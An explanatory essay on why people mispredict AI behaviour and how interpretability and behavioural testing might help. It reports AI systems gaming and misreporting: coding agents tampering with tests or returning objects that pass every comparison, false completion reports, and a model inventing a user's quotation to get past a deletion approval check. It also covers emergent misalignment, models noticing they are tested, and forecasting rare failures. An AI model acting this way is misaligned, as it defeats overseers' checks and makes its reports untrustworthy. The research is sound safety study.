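# Transparency and interpretability as a response to poor human predictions of advanced AI behaviour

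## Why AI safety depends on predicting behaviour

An AI system is transparent to the degree that people can inspect its workings well enough to explain or anticipate what it does. Interpretability research tries to explain how a system produces its behaviour, mostly by examining what happens inside it. Such explanations can help a bank customer understand why a system refused a loan, or help an engineer repair a fault, but their main use for safety is prediction. Companies release AI systems into situations that nobody tested beforehand, and people often fail to foresee what the systems will do there. Understanding the process behind the behaviour might help people foresee more of it.

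### How developers make a language model

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) contrasts modern AI with an aeroplane's autopilot. Put simply, an autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote, such as raising the nose when it drops. After an odd manoeuvre, an engineer can find the rule that caused it. A language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants and coding tools, is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights rather than on a list of written rules.

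An automatic procedure sets the weights during training. The network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the procedure compares each prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, narrower set of examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training the models on internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models, then fine-tuning them to produce an assistant with the values that the company has set out in a document. A developer can also turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its commands and returns the results, so that it can work through a task in many steps.

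The weights stay fixed while people use the model. The activations are the numbers the network computes in turning an input into an output, so they change with each new input.

Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right name for a neural network, because researchers can inspect every weight and understand the arithmetic. But they lack a way to connect the weights with concepts that people care about. A simple model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling has one weight for each, and anyone can interpret them. In a deep network, each weight acts together with many others. Kästner and Crook add in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that programmers specify only the architecture, which is the layout of the network before training. The structure that matters for behaviour emerges later, as parts of the network take on specialised roles that the programmers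 usually did not anticipate. A developer can therefore know the whole design without knowing how the finished system gets from a question to an answer.

Training also covers only some situations. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs that differ from it systematically are called out-of-distribution. For a model trained on short programming exercises, another short exercise is in-distribution, while a month's work on a bank's payment software is out-of-distribution. When a model has been trained on much of the public internet, it is often hard to tell which kind an input is.

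### Three forecasts about one coding agent

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test, a short piece of code that checks whether the program gives the right answer. People could try to forecast several things about the agent. Some are much harder to forecast than others, and they matter for different purposes.

One possible forecast is the exact edit the agent will make. Hardly anyone needs this forecast, since a company that could write down the edit in advance would not need the agent. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes predictability as a research field, argues more generally that people want AI outputs they could not have produced themselves, so it makes more sense to predict outcomes such as performance or safety than every step.

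Another forecast is how often, over many jobs, the agent will tamper with the failing test instead of repairing the program. Tampering has to be defined carefully because editing tests is ordinary work. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of the sets of changes that coding agents submit add or modify test files, compared with 13% for other contributors. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment with four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests. A narrower screen found no step in which an agent had marked a test to be skipped, and none in which the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed.

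How often a model misbehaves can vary greatly with the conditions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. It told agents to follow the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, a leading model of the time, passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set of realistic software projects and 2.9% in a set of short exercises. The wording of the instructions mattered even more. On another version of the short exercises, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under loose instructions and in 1% when told to stop and report any flawed test, though every version of the instructions forbade changing the tests. The choice of instructions made no significant difference to performance on the original, solvable tasks, so observing the model only on those tasks would have given no warning. A forecast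 of how often a model will cheat therefore applies only to certain conditions, and the forecaster has to know which conditions matter.

The frequency also depends on what one counts. Anthropic screened the training of Mythos 5.1 for a related kind of cheating, in which the model looks for answers or hidden tests outside the task materials. In one group of training environments, the screen flagged attempts in roughly a fifth of episodes. In a large family of coding environments, cheating that earned a reward occurred in about 0.06% of episodes.

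The last forecast is whether the agent would ever hide that it had tampered with a test. A single confirmed case would prove that it would, but honest reports can't rule it out, however many there are, because the next situation may differ from all those before. A related question is how often models give false reports. In a set of environments shared with earlier models, an automatic classifier at Anthropic flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes because the model's final account contradicted what it had done. The classifier catches only clear-cut cases, so the true rate may be higher.

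An AI agent can give a false report without trying to conceal anything. One agent in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* began its message by saying that it had implemented both functions, although its work failed the hidden test. It then disclosed that its own tests were failing because a software package was missing. A case from Anthropic's internal use looks worse. When a check required the user's approval before a deletion, Fable 5.1 attributed to the user a quotation they had never written. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. It also acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of test sessions, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

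### A claim of safety is a forecast

For safety, the forecasts that matter are therefore how often a system will do something and whether it ever will. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more general argument in an essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They argue that calling a system safe means saying that running it will lead, or at least tend to lead, to outcomes within some acceptable set. That set can be broad (humanity survives) or narrow (the system does not lie to its operators). Most of the situations in question have not happened yet, so anyone who vouches for the system is predicting its behaviour, whatever method they used to reach their verdict. The same holds for alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose values match people's, because nobody can know that a system is aligned without knowing what it will work towards.

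Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that safety does not require a forecast of every output, although they suspect that even the forecasts it does require may be impossible for systems more intelligent than people. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* takes a more practical approach, in which safety means using a system only where it is predictably safe. If p(x) is the estimated probability of harm under conditions x, the operator sets a threshold t and refuses to run the system whenever p(x) is greater than t. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that have the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and for two of the cars it is hard to find any pattern. The owner of the first car can keep it off mountain roads, but knowing the average does not help the owner of a car without a clear pattern decide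 when to use it.

Restricting what an AI system can do makes its inclinations matter less. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, though the agents also did worse on honest tasks. When the agents could read the tests but not change them, honest performance recovered and some cheating continued, e.g. programs that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Restrictions reduce the range of behaviour that somebody has to predict, but choosing the right ones still requires predicting what the agent will try.

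A more philosophical objection is that knowing a system's goals would be enough. People watching AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could not predict its next move, but they could be confident that the move would bring it closer to winning. If developers knew that a system had good goals, they could perhaps leave the details to the system.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that attributing a goal to a system already involves predicting its behaviour, and they consider three things "goal" could mean. First, a goal may be a summary of what a system tends to do, as when "rabbits want carrots" means that rabbits tend to eat them. In this sense, "it has no wish to harm people" only restates the prediction that it will not harm them. Second, a goal may be something the system acquired in training. Their example is a robot that learns to find a red square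 in a maze. When it is released into the world and given red paint, it starts to paint the ground red, because it had learned to prefer red ground. Everything it did in the maze fitted both the goal of finding the red square and the goal of being on red ground. Third, a goal may be something that engineers built in directly. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that knowing such a goal would solve the problem, but today's most promising systems contain no such component.

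The reply is strongest when goals are understood as summaries of behaviour, because the objection is then circular. For learned goals, it shows only that good behaviour in training does not reveal which goal the system learned. Somebody might still discover the goal another way, for instance by examining the robot's network, and then predict the incident with the paint. Knowing a system's goals would then be a way of predicting its behaviour, which is a reason to investigate them.

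These arguments don't yet show that predicting a system's behaviour requires looking inside it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* explicitly separates its programme from interpretability, since one can fit a second, simpler model to a system's past results and use it to estimate where the system will succeed or fail, without explaining how the system works. That may well be enough for bends and fog. But the second model learns only from cases already observed and conditions that somebody thought to record.

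### Olah's comparison with code review

The current argument that interpretability could fill this gap dates from a 2021 text by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published in *Interpretability*, part of an Open Philanthropy call for research proposals. Olah divides the possible safety failures of neural networks into known and unknown ones. Known problems are those that developers can easily anticipate before release or easily observe in the model's behaviour. Tests catch these problems, and it is reasonable to hope that human feedback will then fix them. Unknown problems are those that nobody thought to test for, and Olah saw no comparably clear remedy for them.

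Test tampering provides examples of both kinds. Once developers have thought of it, they can check for edited test files, but that check would have missed what some of the models studied by Zhong and colleagues did. Those models left the test files alone and returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything, so every comparison in the test succeeded.

Olah also points out that even an anticipated problem may survive training. A model may behave well on the training distribution and fail outside it, or, in the extreme case, behave well on purpose during training. The worry has since become more practical. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models say more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspect they are being tested, which Anthropic thinks makes their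 behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Olah's proposal rests on a comparison with ordinary software. Engineers test programs, but to find faults that nobody anticipated, they read the code, review each other's work and sometimes verify a program mathematically, all of which requires code that people can understand. Olah suggests thinking of a network's weights as the assembly instructions of a complex program, the low-level commands that a processor executes and that people find very hard to follow. If researchers could translate the weights back into readable algorithms, an auditor could find a dangerous one without having imagined it first. Olah therefore asked for methods that can discover unanticipated algorithms without assuming beforehand what the network computes.

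CLIP, a network that matches images with text, provided some early evidence for this. In Bergal and Beckstead's call, Olah notes that researchers had found parts of CLIP that respond to religion, age, mental health and pregnancy, while most work on bias looked at a few categories such as race and gender. Kästner and Crook describe a case in CLIP that is closer to prediction. When someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had given no reason to expect this. Researchers who examined the network found components that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes it easy to predict the effect of other labels. Both cases are encouraging, but they come from a single model that handles images.

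The comparison with code is imperfect because programmers write code partly so that colleagues can read it, while nothing in ordinary training pushes a network towards being readable. Kästner and Crook would prefer researchers to study a complex network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour down into functions, locating the parts responsible and intervening on them. Even when people can read code, they can't always predict what it will do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that very few programs behave as intended under all circumstances, as the difficulty of computer security shows.

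Olah's text introduced an idea and describes an aspiration, so it does not show what the tools of 2026 can do. Olah wrote that nobody at the time fully understood any non-trivial neural network. The closest was InceptionV1, an image classifier for which researchers could account for about 30% of the neurons. The largest circuit (a connected group of parts within a network) that anyone had reverse engineered detects curves in pictures. It had about 50,000 weights, many orders of magnitude fewer than the language models of that year.

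## How well people predict what AI systems will do

Olah's proposal matters most if people can't predict an AI system's behaviour by easier means, such as experience with similar systems. Researchers have tested this by asking experts how surprising a result would be and by asking ordinary users to predict a model's answers and choices. These studies concern forecasts of behaviour. Forecasts of capability, meaning how soon AI will be able to do something, have also been poor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a mid-2022 survey in which experts expected it to take years for AI to write a high-school history essay, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 managed within months.

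### A surprise from insecure code

The best-known surprise is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported it in February 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how they discovered it by accident. They collected 6,000 requests for code, such as a function that copies a file, each paired with an AI's answer containing a security flaw. They did not label the code as insecure. They then fine-tuned several models on these examples, including GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time.

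The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they asked about other things. It refused to provide a recipe for napalm, but in reply to harmless questions it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did so. A tester who had checked only whether the model refused dangerous requests might have passed it.

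The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control datasets that make the result even harder to anticipate. One paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the assistant's answers were identical to those in the main experiment. Neither resulting model showed misalignment. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and someone who inspected only the answers in the training data could not have told the harmful dataset from the educational one.

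Before publishing, the team described various experimental results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. It was sensible to ask before people knew the outcome, since many results seem obvious afterwards. But surprise ratings are a weak kind of forecast, because they don't show how probable the respondents thought the result was or what they expected instead.

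Later experiments suggest that their doubts were partly justified. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 models with publicly available weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and had both copies complete 240 sentences. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model's secure-code copy wrote "end the friendship", while its insecure-code copy described hunting the person down with a gun. Only 2 of the 12 models became misaligned in both of two training runs, and each of those models had more than 200 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original 20% came from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, whereas the rate on the 48 questions fixed in advance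 was 6%.

A misalignment rate as low as 6% needs to be compared with the rate after harmless training. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, reports that after fine-tuning on harmless examples of aesthetic and scatological preferences, 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers counted as misaligned. Another study had found 4.01% after training on misaligned code. The secure-code control resolves this objection for GPT-4o, but not for other models with similarly low rates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also cites evidence that the same answers yield quite different rates under a different judge or cut-off.

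Other small details matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. After removing that difference, the experimenters could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Some training data have a stronger effect than insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers who trained models on bad medical or financial advice got malicious answers 40% of the time.

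An expert who expected nothing to happen would have been right about most of the open models and wrong about GPT-4o. The behaviour is still hard to forecast, because a forecaster would need to know how model size, the choice of data and even response length affect the outcome. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training length also matters. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Researchers still disagree about why the effect occurs. One proposal from OpenAI is that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model learned earlier.

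### How users generalise from a few answers

Most people who rely on AI form their expectations of it from a handful of answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how seeing one answer changes what people expect of another. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough that a small language model trained on the judgements could predict many of them.

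Vafa and colleagues used that small model as a stand-in for people when they compared eight larger ones. Let b be a person's confidence that a model will answer a question correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

The first term raises the score for confidence in right answers, and the second raises it for doubt about wrong ones. The number α sets how much the wrong answers count. A person with a given α uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so the threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. GPT-4 had the best average score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at 99% (0.379).

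Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for a difference between models is weak, because the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392. The poor performance of all eight models is more striking. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so it implies that people would have had roughly 60% confidence in every model's wrong answers.

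The study also shows why a better model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good on every question. But users who see it solve hard calculus problems may trust it with all of mathematics, and will then get more wrong answers than users who give the first model only arithmetic.

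*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants carried their expectations from one task to the next, apparently because they formed a single opinion of the AI instead of one for each kind of task.

### Errors on easy questions

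Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from three families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a text. They rated difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people that participants expected to answer wrongly. All the models did worse as the difficulty rose, but they also failed on some of the easiest questions, so users cannot avoid all errors by being careful only with hard ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

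When participants checked the models' answers in a second experiment, they often accepted wrong ones as correct. The models' errors and the participants' oversights were both rare enough for safe use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Older models had often failed to produce any usable answer, so users could at least tell something was wrong, but newer models more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

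These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the study left out systems that use external tools or elaborate reasoning. More recent results still show only a partial match between what humans and machines find difficult. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, the correlation between how hard a question was for students and for AI models was 0.32 in one examination and 0.33 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested eight systems on questions about the European Union's AI Act. Their answers were worse on questions that an annotator had rated harder, but mistakes in the references they cited were practically unrelated to difficulty (a correlation of about −0.01), so a lawyer who double-checked only the hard questions would miss many of the wrong references.

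In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find that mistakes on easy tasks put users off more than mistakes on hard ones, although they had expected to. They showed 577 Americans an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and got one, three or five wrong, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

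Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI that is unlike a person as long as they can learn its pattern of errors. A calculator, for example, is predictable even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. In their experiment the pattern was easy to notice because the errors depended only on the complexity of the diagram. The errors in the citations about the AI Act had no such pattern.

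### Predicting what an AI will choose

An AI agent also makes choices that have no correct answer, such as how much risk to take with a user's money. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) asked 300 Americans to make nine economic decisions and then predict GPT-4o's average choice when it made the same decisions for a user. Participants earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the correct figure. The table shows the averages for five of the decisions.

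| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Tokens given out of 100 when the stranger receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number chosen from 0 to 100 when the winner is closest to two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

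In every decision the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o had chosen. He and colleagues express this as

1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|),

where P is the average prediction, Y is GPT-4o's average choice and X is people's own average choice. The result is 1 if the prediction matches the model exactly and 0 if it matches people exactly. For the gift to a stranger it is 0.20, which was the highest of the nine. The lowest was 0.08.

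Participants also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o, so those who gave more away expected it to be more generous. Frequent AI users made no better predictions than other participants. Another 300 people, who predicted the choices of other participants instead, did much better. For example, they expected an average gift of 24 tokens, and the actual average was 20.

The experiment used a single model, which had to answer immediately without reasoning, and participants got no feedback to learn from. He and his colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think people's tendency to project their own preferences onto models will last longer, because people with different preferences will keep making different predictions about the same model.

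### Two releases that surprised their developer

Developers know far more about their models than users do, but they are surprised too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions in ways the company had not intended. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI's own specification for its models has a section against sycophancy (Fortune, 2025), so the company had released a model with a problem it had already anticipated. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, explained that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side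 effects.

The next year's case was sillier, but OpenAI traced it in more detail. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, but the habit became much more common with GPT-5.4.

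OpenAI's investigators found that a personality option called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had used an automatic reward during training to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem that didn't. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Some of the models' answers also went into later training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and employees who tested the model noticed the mentions of goblins immediately.

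As with insecure code, training under one condition changed behaviour under others. OpenAI found the cause by counting words and comparing rewards, without needing to examine the network's internals, but only after the habit had spread to several models. On its alignment blog, OpenAI accepts that some unknown problems will inevitably appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real-world use.

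### Forecasts that come true

We can't estimate from these cases how often developers are surprised. A company has little reason to publish an investigation of an update that behaved as planned, and emergent misalignment became well known partly because it was strange. Vafa and colleagues also looked for pairs of questions that would change people's minds, so their data contain more such pairs than everyday use would.

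Within a given kind of task, people can tell roughly which questions a model is more likely to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues stress the models' errors on easy questions, but in nearly every case they examined, they also found a strong relation between how difficult people find a question and how accurately the models answer it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday questions about cause and effect to 142 people and 46 language models, and the models tended to fail on the same questions as the people. Participants did not have to predict the models' answers, but a person's own sense of which questions were tricky would have been a useful guide.

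Forecasts can be mostly correct and still be useless for safety. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some harmless and some flawed, and tested each for 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour rose appreciably in only about 22% of the cases they set aside for testing forecasts. A forecaster who always predicted that nothing would go wrong would be right in about 78% of those cases but would never warn of a problem.

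Chen and colleagues measured how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case that goes wrong than to one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The best of the leading AI models they asked scored 0.65. A system that combined an AI's reading of the training data with the past frequency of each kind of misbehaviour and the model's behaviour before fine-tuning scored 0.80. This misbehaviour is therefore partly predictable from information available before training. All the forecasters were AI systems, so it is unknown how well human experts would do on the same cases.

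## What behavioural tests can and cannot show about new situations

A developer can forecast how a model will behave in use by running it many times and extrapolating from the results. These tests are black-box methods, because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use its internals, such as weights and activations. Black-box forecasts are now good enough to set a demanding baseline for transparency tools.

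### What a clean record implies

Suppose a coding agent completes 10,000 test jobs without tampering with a test. Let p be the probability that it tampers in any one job. If the jobs are independent, the chance of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 10,000 clean jobs, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

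The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the probability of failure. If the agent goes on to do 100 million jobs, the clean record is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 expected cases of tampering. The developer would need about 300 million clean jobs to bring that upper bound down to one.

The calculation assumes that somebody would notice every failure and that the tests are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet in use. The second assumption often fails. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, for example, a clean record under strict instructions would have given no upper limit on how often GPT-5 cheated under loose ones. Repeating the same prompts doesn't make the sample more representative. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model,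 but to only 90 prompts, so it provides much less evidence about other prompts than about those 90.

Running the same prompt many times reveals failures that a single answer would miss, because a model's answers can vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful answers from a "safe" model were in many cases rare, but common enough to occur at the scale of real use.

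A developer can fix the failures that testing has found, and may worry more about kinds that haven't appeared yet. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) treat this as a version of an old problem in ecology, which is to estimate, after observing many animals, the chance that the next one will belong to a new species. The classic Good-Turing estimate is the share of observations whose species has appeared exactly once. If 10,000 test jobs include 20 kinds of failure that occurred once each, the chance that the next job shows a new kind is about 20 in 10,000.

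Developers usually check test results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied. This makes an ordinary confidence bound too optimistic, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Li and colleagues constructed a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks the results, and extended it to tests that differ from real use, provided the difference is known. The bound applies to how often new kinds of failure will occur, but not to how bad they will be.

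### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations between users and an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, the same grader counted misbehaviour in its real conversations.

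Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%.

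For GPT-5.4, the one model whose predictions the team fixed before seeing the results, assuming that nothing would change worked about as well overall as replay. Many rates hardly changed, and replay had the smaller error on 8 of the 11 that did. Replay's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

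Calculator hacking also shows that replay can reveal behaviour nobody had thought to test for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automatic audit of replayed conversations later detected it. Olah wanted interpretability for unknown problems of this kind, although calculator hacking was fairly common and the team already knew about it when they ran the audit.

Replaying old conversations will probably miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with abilities or tools that its predecessor lacked, and replaying them one at a time misses behaviour that occurs only when many agents interact.

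### Extrapolating to rarer failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. The method uses a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query causes a failure. For example, a model might refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas every time in a small test, yet still have a 0.01% chance of giving them. Researchers can measure this probability by sampling many answers to the query or, for a specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word.

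The method extrapolates from the riskiest queries in the test to the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

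log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) is 1/n by definition, and solving for Q(n) gives the forecast:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Converting the score back into a probability gives exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100,000, and one query in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two points, −log p falls by a fifth, from 11.5 to 9.2. A straight line in ψ means that it falls by another fifth each time n grows tenfold. The riskiest query in 100,000 should then have a probability of about 0.28%, and the riskiest in 10 million about 2.3%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures.

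Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

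They also forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of many system prompts (the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job). The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful.

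These deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, and the test queries always came from the same source as the deployment queries. Even then, tests can miss rare failures, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about a hundred. When these rare prompts differ in kind from the rest, the line does not describe them.

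Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They point out that no forecaster can predict a model's behaviour on rare inputs if its behaviour on common inputs carries little information about them. To address this, they fine-tune the model until its worst cases lie near the line, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third.

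### Training data that fit several rules

More tests from the same source reduce sampling error, but they don't show which rule a model has learned when several rules fit the training and test data equally well. Researchers call this underspecification. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, describes an image classifier that had learned to recognise chocolate sauce by looking for spoons, because pictures labelled "chocolate sauce" in its training collection often contained one. The rules "contains chocolate sauce" and "contains a spoon" give the same answer on many pictures from that collection, so a high score on test pictures from it would not reveal which rule the classifier had learned. A picture of a spoon beside a bowl of soup would reveal this, because the two rules give different answers for it.

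Developers of early medical models made the same mistake. They trained and tested a model on one hospital's data and concluded that it would work at another. As Shen notes, their results were evidence only that it would work at the first.

When the system is an agent, the ambiguous rule may be its goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles well.

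Throughout training, "get the coin" and "go to the far right" had earned exactly the same reward. Ten million more tests on the original kind of level would therefore not have shown which goal the agent had learned, however low an upper bound they put on its failure rate. A handful of levels with the coin in a new place were enough to show it. The experimenters also found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the error much less common. Both the test and the fix took little effort, but someone first had to realise that the coin's position mattered. When a language model is trained on much of the internet, its training data contains far more such coincidences than anyone could list.

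### Systems that recognise a test

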